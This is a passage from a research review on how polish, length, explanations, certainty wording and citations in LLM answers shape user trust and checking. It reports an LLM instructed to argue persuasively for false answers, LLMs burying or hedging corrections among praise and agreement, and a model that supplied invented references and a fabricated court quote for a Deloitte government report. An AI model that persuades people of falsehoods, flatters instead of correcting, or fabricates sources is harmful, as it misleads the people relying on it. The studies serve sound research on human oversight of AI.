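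The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, where 0.5 is chance, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. Length therefore raised trust without clearly making participants worse at judging answers, although they were only slightly better than chance even with the shortest replies.

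The researchers suggest that participants read the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy. They cite an experiment in which readers found longer scientific peer reviews more persuasive and informative, even though the extra length added no information. But the LLMs' long explanations often contained more reasons than the short ones, and the researchers did not measure how easy they were to read, so participants may have been responding to the number of reasons, the fluency or the length.

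A smaller experiment suggests that longer is not always worse for catching errors. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 items adapted from a test of critical thinking. Each item came with an explanation and a conclusion from GPT-5, and participants said whether the LLM's response was correct. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the 15. They sorted the responses, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. In the table, the first two columns of figures come from their statistical model and d′ is calculated from them:

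| Length | Wrong responses caught (95% interval) | Right responses rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% | 0.3 |

Participants caught more errors and rejected fewer correct responses when the responses were medium-length. If the result is real, they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. This length might give readers enough reasoning to check without tiring them.

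The evidence for this is weak, however. The intervals are wide, and those for short and medium responses overlap. Friedman and colleagues also used only one explanation per item, rather than three versions of different lengths, so the comparison rests on seven wrong responses divided among three groups. One or two unusually obvious errors could have produced the peak in the middle.

The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. A careful reader could notice that the two didn't match, and one participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A homeowner reading about circuit breakers wouldn't get that clue if the reasoning and the conclusion were both wrong. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. Steyvers and colleagues found that length makes people more trusting, and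 Friedman's result is a reason to test whether some lengths make certain errors easier to find.

### Explanations

LLMs usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these reasons and, separately, links to sources affect people. They showed 308 US adults answers from an invented LLM called Theta to questions such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" (The share is about 48%.) Each participant answered eight questions, four of which Theta got right.

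| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.61 |

Even when Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong. This is because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. Many participants probably found the wrong answer more plausible before they saw Theta's answer, so Theta did not mislead all of the 78% who agreed with it.

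When answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. Explanations therefore increased reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, as Kim and colleagues conclude, but the figures don't show that they made people worse at telling the two apart. Overall accuracy rose slightly, although agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise because it was already high.

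Explanations also made people less inclined to question Theta. When it gave a wrong answer with nothing else, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. When it added an explanation, only 28% did. Asking for more detail is one of the few ways a person without domain knowledge might uncover a mistake, so the drop in questions could matter more in a real conversation than the 5-point rise in agreement.

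Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. It said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Readers need no special knowledge of Brazil to see that 213 is about half of 430, but most still accepted the answer. (Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers did not plant them, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.)

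Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used harder questions in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and asked whether an AI's answers were correct. Half of the answers were correct. Participants saw either the answer alone or the answer with added text, and 25 participants saw each version.

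An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74%, and of wrong ones from 54% to 58%. The researchers describe such explanations as "persuasive but not informative", although acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest with no explanation (47%, compared with 44%). With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance. The safest reading is that explanations made people more likely to accept answers and had no clear effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

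The same experiment shows more clearly how misleading it can be to feel that an explanation helped. Some participants saw the AI's reasoning trace, the long series of steps it generates before answering. When they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time. When they said it hadn't, they accepted it 36% of the time. Yet Palod and colleagues' figures imply that answers were right only about 55% of the time when participants called the trace helpful, and about 44% of the time when they didn't. Participants treated a weak sign of correctness as a strong one. Some may instead have decided that an answer was right and then called its trace helpful.

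An LLM can also produce persuasive arguments for false answers on demand. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for. In the last discussion, which was about a question the student had felt unsure about, the LLM always argued against the student's answer.

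After about a minute of conversation, 79% of the students switched. Their average confidence in their answer rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The LLM succeeded 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students had read a warning that their adviser might not always be correct.

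Participants also learned after each discussion whether their new answer was right. In later experiments, Jones and colleagues withheld this information from some or all participants. Across the experiments, an LLM that had always been wrong persuaded people without this feedback 48% of the time, while one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. These people had apparently learned nothing useful from their earlier conversations. Participants were responding to the LLM's arguments as well as their presentation, and the LLM was instructed to persuade them, unlike ordinary chatbots. But the experiments show that a good argument from an LLM can be poor evidence for its conclusion.

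### Expressed certainty

The certainty an LLM expresses also affects users' trust. For all three LLMs in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants had the least confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure", more in those with "somewhat sure" and the most in those with "sure".

Asking an LLM to sound unsure can change its reasoning as well as its tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The LLM correctly answered that they have the same velocity. In the unsure version, it added that they might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Participants who doubted such an answer may have been reacting to the odd reasoning rather than the words "not sure".

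Unlike length, certainty could help users judge whether an answer is right, because an LLM's internal probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether its answer is correct. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability that the LLM assigned to the letter it chose. On trivia questions, they asked the LLM whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

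On multiple-choice questions, the LLMs were somewhat overconfident in their answers, but users, who never saw the LLMs' confidence scores, were much more overconfident in them. The researchers use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between how well the LLM's confidence matches its real accuracy and how well users' confidence does. In an invented example in the paper, an LLM gives its answer a 46% chance of being right, and a user who reads the explanation gives it 95%.

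To see whether better wording would close this gap, the researchers went back to their data and kept only the ratings for which the wording suited the LLM's probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In this subset, participants' confidence was closer to the LLM's accuracy and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same cue can therefore mislead people or inform them, depending on whether it varies with the chance of being right. (This was a simulation with existing data, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot that always worked this way.)

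However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions in this subset were no more accurate. They could see that the LLM was probably wrong but didn't know enough to choose a better answer. "I am not sure" would be useful to the homeowner mainly as a reason to call an electrician.

### Citations

Citations let readers check an answer, but they can also reassure readers who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions each of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five per answer. Some of those shown citations got links to relevant pages, which the researchers found by searching Google for the answer. The rest got links taken from other participants' questions, which were usually irrelevant.

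Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked where the links led on only 193 of 1,976 answers, although they could see the address by moving the mouse over the citation number.

In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or what they saw may have made them suspicious. The experiment did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it shows that citations affected trust but not whether they made people better or worse at spotting errors.

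Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults, and registered their plan in advance. Participants read Google's AI search answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted the answers. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a very small effect that the researchers could detect only because they had so many participants.

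The researchers also altered some of the references. Participants trusted answers with an invalid link about as much as answers whose links were all valid, and the 0.02-point difference could easily be due to chance. But the researchers replaced only one link in each altered answer, usually with a broken one, and participants who opened no links could not have known. This may be why they didn't find that bad citations reduced trust, while Ding and colleagues, who replaced all the citations, did.

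In the experiment, references also significantly raised trust in one answer that contained a mistake. Asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI had included measures for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. The experiment does not show that citations make people believe false statements in general, because the text of each answer was the same with good and bad links.

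Signs of doubt had a larger effect than citations. In another version, Li and Aral highlighted some statements in orange to show that Google had found conflicting evidence or nothing relevant. On some answers, they also highlighted supported statements in green. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Participants rated whole answers, so it is unclear whether they came to doubt the statements that deserved it or became warier of everything.

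In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. When the AI system, Theta, gave no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68%. The sources were real pages that mostly contained accurate information, so they often contradicted wrong answers.

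Readers had to open the links to find this out, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, people who saw links but didn't open any got 24%, and people who saw no links got about 20%. Those who clicked may have been more careful in general, yet they still got most of the questions wrong, which suggests that access to accurate evidence often doesn't prevent mistakes. Participants clicked far more often in a smaller study where a researcher watched them work with ChatGPT (64%, compared with 26%), so people probably check less than supervised experiments suggest.

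Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though fewer people agreed with the wrong answer. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because it came from people who had used the links to reject Theta's answer. Others may have been reassured just by seeing a source.

By contrast, physicians in the experiment on clinical questions resisted far fewer wrong recommendations when a citation seemed to support them. The difference probably lies in the sources. An accurate page that contradicts a wrong answer helps readers who open it, but a page that appears to support the answer can mislead even those who check.

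### Whether polish affects novices more than experts

There is little direct evidence that polish sways novices more than experts, though it seems likely. None of these experiments on LLM answers tested participants' knowledge of the subject and then compared how polish affected those who knew more and those who knew less. Kim and colleagues cite older psychological research that supports the idea but did not involve LLMs. In that research, superficial features affected people's judgements of explanations more when they had little time or prior knowledge.

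The experiment by Palod and colleagues comes closest to testing whether explanations harm novices more. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Among those who said they didn't, an explanation arguing for the answer raised the share of correct judgements from 47% to 51%. Among those who said they did, it lowered the share from 80% to 77%. Explanations therefore didn't appear to harm novices more, but the groups were small and participants may have been wrong about what they knew.

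Self-rated knowledge also made little difference in a study by Steyvers and colleagues, which compared participants who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right with those who expected to get fewer. For one LLM, the AUC was 0.60 for the first group and 0.58 for the second, and the difference was not significant. Few participants were likely to be experts, and self-ratings are a poor substitute for a knowledge test.

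Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among people without a college degree and among people who had never worked in technology. This is evidence about education and experience with technology more than about knowledge of the subject, since someone can have a degree and know nothing about vaccine schedules. People with degrees also trusted the AI's answers more to begin with, which complicates the idea that education makes people sceptical.

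In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, an argument for the truth had an advantage over an argument for a falsehood only when students had been very confident in their original answers. Some of these students presumably knew the subject and could find fault with a false argument, as the expert does in the log-odds example. But students can also be confident and wrong, so confidence is an imperfect measure of knowledge.

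A better experiment would test people's knowledge first, then show them right and wrong answers in plain and polished versions with the same content. If the log-odds model is right, polish should move novices' beliefs by more percentage points than experts', but by about the same amount in log-odds. A larger shift in log-odds among novices would mean that they also give polish more weight. If experts became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in the polished versions, that would suggest polish made them read less carefully.

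## Why finished-looking work is challenged less than rough work

A person can doubt an answer without saying so. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made participants much less likely to question a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to agree with it. The explanations probably answered some participants' questions, while others may have had doubts but no longer knew what to ask.

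Challenging an answer takes effort, whether that means asking for a source, pointing out a gap or redoing a step. Someone who never makes that effort will look the same as someone who believes everything they read.

### When a challenge is worth making

A simple way to set out the decision is to say that a challenge is worth making when

$$p\,q\,L > C$$

Here $p$ is the reader's estimate of the chance that the work is wrong, $q$ is the chance that her challenge would expose the error, $L$ is the harm the error would do her, and $C$ is the time, effort and sometimes embarrassment involved in challenging it. Doubt affects only $p$. A reader with plenty of doubt will still keep quiet if she doesn't know what to ask (a low $q$) or if checking would take all afternoon (a high $C$).

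Some evidence suggests that people do weigh the effort of checking in this way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but they did in hard ones, where checking the AI's explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it. However, anyone can trace a path through a maze, while a homeowner checking a wiring diagram may have to learn the subject first.

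### How a finished look could discourage challenges

People usually polish their work last. An accountant who has given a report a cover page and charts has normally checked the sums first, since correcting them later could mean redoing the layout. A finished look was therefore decent evidence that somebody had checked the work, and a reader who still relies on it will set $p$ too low for AI output. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* that older advice about when to show polished designs assumed that polish took a lot of effort, and with AI it takes little. Polish can mislead experts too. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which specialists in knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) over-trusted wrong LLM output that came with helpful-looking visualizations.

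A rough draft also shows readers where to start objecting. It may contain a crossed-out figure, a blank or a step the writer obviously guessed, each of which suggests a question. Finished prose hides these weak points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) raises the related point that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Objecting to complete work can also seem to require a complete alternative. The software designer Miksovsky (2006) wrote that when he shows a hand-drawn sketch, reviewers happily ask for something completely different, because they think they could have drawn it themselves. As the design gets more solid, they comment on smaller details. A practitioner in *The GenUI Study* (2025), which looked at AI-generated screen designs, complained of "too much 'doneness'" and a tendency to use the design as it was.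 This pressure should be weaker with a chatbot, which can't be offended and will produce another version in seconds, but a user who doesn't know that a better version exists still has no reason to request one.

Finally, longer and more complicated work is harder to check. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 software developers decided whether to accept a code revision. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labeling the code as written by a human or by an AI made no clear difference.

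Large size can also make work more likely to be challenged. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites studies finding that larger pull requests (proposed changes to a program that a colleague has to approve) meet more resistance and are less likely to be accepted. But reviewers can send back a change for its size alone, without finding anything wrong with it. A chatbot user who wants an answer has less reason to reject one for its length.

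### The same mistake in notes and in a report

Suppose the homeowner asks a chatbot whether solar panels would pay for themselves. It assumes five hours of full-strength sunshine a day, but her cloudy town gets about three. In one version, it replies with rough notes:

- 10 panels × 400 W = 4 kW
- 4 kW × 5 h full sun × 365 = 7,300 kWh a year
- 7,300 × $0.30 = $2,190 a year
- $12,000 ÷ $2,190 = 5.5 years

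With three hours of sun, the panels would save $1,314 a year and recover their cost in about nine years. The homeowner knows nothing about solar power, but she knows how grey her town is, so she may well question "5 h full sun".

In the other version, the chatbot produces a four-page report. The first page has "Payback: 5.5 years" in a coloured box, the second has a chart of savings over 25 years, and the third has a table of ten assumptions, including five hours of full sun. The report contains every number in the notes, and its calculation has the same error. The chart looks like further evidence, but it only repeats that error for each of the 25 years.

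These invented figures show how she might weigh a challenge if the error would cost her $1,000:

| | Notes | Report | Report, if she doubts it as much as the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance she gives it of being wrong ($p$) | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a challenge exposes the error ($q$) | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Expected gain from a challenge ($pqL$) | $150 | $20 | $60 |
| Cost of a challenge ($C$) | $20 | $75 | $75 |
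| Worth making? | Yes | No | No |

In the last column, she trusts the finished report no more than the rough one, but she lets it pass because she doesn't know which of its many figures to ask about and going through them would take her an hour. A researcher who asked only how much she trusted each version would find no difference between them.

If the report had left out the five hours, she would also have lost information she needed to find the mistake. Real comparisons of rough and finished work often mix up appearance and missing detail.

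### Anthropic's AI Fluency Index

The most direct figures on how people treat finished products from a chatbot come from the AI Fluency Index, published in February 2026. For this, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January, all with several exchanges. An LLM recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 behaviours that Anthropic counts as signs of skilled use. In 1,209 conversations, or 12.3%, Claude produced an artifact, meaning a finished product such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. The table compares these with the other 8,621:

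| What the user did | Difference when there was an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

With this many conversations, chance would rarely produce a gap of even three points. Laziness is also a poor explanation, because people making artifacts gave more instructions and refined the work more. Across the whole sample, users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined the work, and four times as likely to identify missing context. One would therefore expect more questioning in artifact conversations, but there was less.

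Anthropic offers three possible reasons. Users may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished. They may make artifacts for tasks where facts matter less than looks or function, such as designing a screen rather than analysing a legal question. Or they may check the work outside the chat, where Anthropic could not see it, by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

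The last reason is serious because people naturally check a program by running it. Users may also phrase criticism differently when they have a product to point at. Someone who notices that a budget spreadsheet leaves out tax may just type "add tax", which is as much an instruction as an objection. Whether that counted as identifying missing context would depend on how the LLM classified it.

The study is correlational, as Anthropic acknowledges. It compared conversations with and without artifacts and did not measure polish, so a rough ten-line script counted as an artifact while a well-formatted chat reply did not. It also did not record whether Claude's work contained mistakes, so it can't show what share of them users caught. Anthropic's claim that "polished outputs coincide with lower rates of critical evaluation" therefore goes further than its data. The figures are consistent with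 a finished look discouraging challenges, but they would look much the same if artifact users did all their checking outside the conversation.

Users' visible actions can also be a poor guide to how carefully they think. In *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), students who changed an AI's suggestions did not score significantly higher on evaluating information than students who accepted them. Presumably, some who accepted a suggestion had thought about it and found it good.

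### What code reviewers say and do

Code reviewers are a useful comparison because their job is to challenge other people's work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 of them in 31 countries, and 65% said they start out trusting AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If they still had some uncertainty after their review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

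*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over the same period, the typical code change did not get smaller, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell.

The study attributes this to habit and a growing workload. Reviewers could also have learned, correctly, that most of the agents' code was fine, and the approval figures don't show how much faulty code got through. Either way, reviewers challenged the work less as it became familiar, so a low rate of challenge doesn't by itself show that polish is responsible.

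### Sketches and polished designs

*Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation* (Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues, 2008) cites a designer named Wong, who reported in 1992 that when she showed colleagues a formal prototype, they commented on colours and fonts, although she wanted their views on the overall design. She began converting her computer prototypes back into paper sketches.

Yeung and colleagues tested the idea with 30 students and five designs for web forms, each with 22 deliberate errors. They showed the designs in five formats. One was a hand-drawn sketch on paper, and the other four were on a tablet computer: one hand-drawn, two partly tidied, and one fully tidied, with straight lines, exact alignment and a formal typeface. The researchers rotated the designs so that each appeared in every format. The students had up to 12 minutes per design to make any changes that would improve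 it.

The more finished a design looked, the fewer of the planted errors the students corrected. On the tablet, they corrected significantly fewer in the fully tidied design than in the hand-drawn one, though neighbouring levels of tidiness did not differ significantly. They also made fewer changes of any kind to the fully tidied design, so they may have been less willing to alter a neat design rather than worse at seeing its faults. They corrected about 2.4 more errors in the paper sketch than in the hand-drawn tablet design, even though the two looked equally rough.

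However, Yeung and colleagues cite a study by Walker and colleagues that found no difference between rough and polished prototypes when people were looking for usability problems. A finished look may matter less when finding problems is the whole task, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. Yeung and colleagues also cite a study in which people made more substantive changes to a sketched design than to a formal one, but thought they had made more to the formal one because they had spent longer tidying it.

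A finished look can also change the kind of criticism people give. In *Effect of Visual Quality and Animation of Concept Representations on Users' Responses* by Ozcelik Buskermolen, Terken and colleagues (2015), 48 people who had once stayed in hospital gave their views on a patient room with adjustable lighting. Half saw sketchy pictures of it and half saw refined ones. These are the average numbers of comments per person:

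| Type of comment | Sketchy pictures | Refined pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion with reasons | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Opinion without reasons | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Suggestion with reasons | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Suggestion without reasons | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Concern about whether they would really like the room | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The two groups gave about the same number of opinions, but those who saw sketches explained theirs more and drew more on their own time in hospital. The sketches prompted more reservations, though both groups understood the idea equally well and found it equally appealing. The refined pictures made people more confident that the real room would work as shown.

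Participants in both experiments knew they were looking at early designs and that the researchers wanted their input. A chatbot user, by contrast, expects an answer and may see a rough one as bad rather than as an invitation to improve it.

People also tend to prefer the polished version. In the experiment by Yeung and colleagues, 17 of the 30 students liked the fully tidied design best, although they corrected it least. The 24 product professionals in the study by Chen and colleagues rated polished AI mockups as better suited to their work than rough ones, even at an early stage of design. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference with text. Its 69 readers, who had some background in machine learning, rated summaries written by a human and edited by an LLM highest for clarity and trustworthiness. They gave the lowest ratings to summaries the LLM had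 written by itself, so AI involvement alone does not explain the high ratings.

### Hard-to-read type

If people accept text too easily when it reads smoothly, making it harder to read might make them think more carefully. A well-known 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues seemed to confirm this. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Students who saw the puzzles in ordinary type solved 1.90 on average, and those who saw them in hard-to-read type solved 2.45.

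*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, none of which found a significant benefit from hard-to-read type. Across all 7,367 participants, people solved an average of 1.43 puzzles in ordinary type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type. The data rule out a gain of more than about a twentieth of a puzzle.

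The original result came entirely from one puzzle, about machines making widgets. Only 4 of the 20 students who saw it in ordinary type solved it, compared with 16 of the 20 who saw it in hard-to-read type. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the group with ordinary type probably scored low by chance.

Defenders of the effect suggested that hard-to-read type might help only people who could solve the puzzles once they stopped to think. Meyer and colleagues tested this by telling participants that the tempting answers were wrong and letting them try again. Among the 2,145 who then solved all three puzzles, hard-to-read type had made no difference to their first attempts. It slowed people down slightly, from 50 seconds to 53, but they may have spent the extra time just making out the words. Other researchers had reported that such type helps people spot the mistake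 in a question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark, but two members of the team failed to replicate that result.

A later study, *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020), found that hard-to-read fonts helped with neither kind of problem, however good people were with numbers. There is also little support for claims that hard-to-read type improves memory. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a meta-analysis of 25 articles, with 3,135 participants, that found no effect on recall. Designers created Sans Forgetica to help people remember what they read, but *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* lists several studies in which it worked no better than ordinary type.

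These failures are evidence against making chatbot answers deliberately rough to prevent uncritical reading. They don't refute the research on sketches, because people can tell from a sketch that the work is unfinished, which they can't infer from a blurry typeface. But if a chatbot made every answer look like a sketch, users would probably just become more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike.

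### Corrections that readers miss

Sometimes a chatbot corrects a user's mistake, and the user only has to notice the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) shows how easily a long, complete reply can hide one. The researchers wrote requests that contained a false statement. In one, for example, a student wanted search terms for an exam topic but had the topic wrong. They sent the requests in five languages to seven LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

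The LLMs objected to the false statement in 65% of their replies. But replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any objection. In 29% of replies, the LLM mixed objections with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. Many objections were indirect, such as a remark that the statement "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".

The researchers then showed a selection of the LLM's replies to 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese, who rated the accuracy of each false statement before and after reading. To imitate a real search for information, participants also had to pick out search terms from the reply. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate 29% of the time after reading a reply that objected only indirectly, and 47% of the time after reading one that plainly called the statement wrong. For German speakers, the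 figures were 29% and 44%.

Chinese speakers did not follow this pattern. Only replies that first agreed and then objected indirectly significantly changed their ratings. The three groups differed in education as well as language, so the reason is unclear. The replies were also technical, and participants had no exam to pass, so real students might read more carefully. Still, even after a plain correction, English speakers failed more than half of the time to mark the statement as inaccurate.

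The researchers could get the LLMs to object more often by starting each reply with "Wait a minute". This also made some LLMs object to true statements.

### Deloitte's invented references

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report on the welfare system, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000). According to the news agency AP, the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quote from a federal court judgment. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model to help write the report and agreed to refund part of the fee.

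Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, caught the errors. Accounting Times reports that he found more than a dozen invented points attributed to his own colleagues. Someone outside the field could have discovered that the papers don't exist, but only by searching for individual references, with no particular reason to suspect one more than another. Rudge knew what his colleagues had written, so he could see the problem by reading. In the earlier inequality, his knowledge raised $p$ and $q$ and brought $C$ close to zero.

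He then told the media, and Fortune (2025) reports that a corrected version appeared on the department's website in early October. Other readers may have noticed something odd in the previous months, but there would be no record of it if they said nothing.

The report's length and Deloitte's name would both have given readers reasons to assume that somebody had already checked it. But the case does not show that the report's professional look protected it from scrutiny, because an invented reference looks much the same in rough notes. In November, Fortune (2025) reported on a similar case, involving fabricated research in a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

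Deloitte said its corrections to the Australian report did not affect the "substantive content, findings, and recommendations". To challenge that, a reader would have to work out which conclusions depended on the nonexistent papers and whether real research supports them. This takes far more knowledge of welfare law than finding out that a paper does not exist.

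## Why AI answers look polished whether or not they are right

Before LLMs, writing a 237-page report like Deloitte's took many hours, which gave the writer many chances to notice that a source didn't exist. An LLM can produce the prose, headings and references in minutes, whether or not they are based on knowledge, so a polished look is now much weaker evidence that the work is right.

### What good writing used to show

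Economists' standard explanation of why such signs work goes back to Michael Spence in 1973. A signal is informative if capable people can produce it more easily than others can. An electrician can write clear steps for replacing a breaker in ten minutes. Someone who knows nothing about wiring would have to read up first, and would either give up or learn enough to avoid some mistakes. Clear instructions therefore came mostly from people who knew what they were doing.

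In the earlier log-odds example, the expert and the novice both added 1 to their belief in an answer because it was polished. The amount they should add is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{polished}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{polished}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose that 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones used to be well written. The ratio is 2.7 and its natural logarithm is about 1, so a reader who saw a well-written answer was right to add about 1 to the log-odds that it was correct. If a chatbot polishes 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, the reader should add only 0.01. A reader who still adds 1 will overestimate the chance that a polished answer is right.

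Formatting now depends largely on a model's default settings and instructions. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables, and suggests a prompt for getting plain paragraphs instead.

### Scientific papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without formal publication. To identify LLM writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then searched newer abstracts for the same word patterns. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words.

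Among papers with no sign of LLM help, those with more complex writing were more likely to have reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among papers with signs of LLM help, those with more complex writing were less likely to. Promotional language followed the same pattern, as did the scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove LLMs caused the reversal. Authors who relied most heavily on an LLM may have had both the most complex prose and the weakest research, or reviewers may have recognised the style and disliked it. Some of the papers were only months old in June 2024 and may still have been under review. Complexity is also only one feature of writing, and Oppenheimer found that it doesn't always appeal to readers.

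A reader who knew which papers had LLM help could still learn something from complex writing, but would have to draw opposite conclusions from it for papers with and without that help. Readers usually don't know which papers had help, so the two patterns partly cancel out.

Judging papers by their writing was also unfair to researchers whose English was worse than their science. After they started using LLMs, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge by the writing will rely on the author's reputation and university instead, which would undo some of this gain.

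### Job applications

Hiring is a more direct test, because an employer eventually finds out whether the applicant can do the job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small projects and attach a short written proposal. They had an LLM score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly for how well the worker tailored it to the job, and used the site's click data to see how long workers spent on each proposal.

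| | Before LLMs | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's AI writing tool) |
| Proposals that took longer to write | Scored higher | Scored lower, if written with the tool |
| Price cut worth as much to an applicant as a typical rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating, per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None |

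(A typical rise here is one standard deviation. Most bids were between $30 and $250.)

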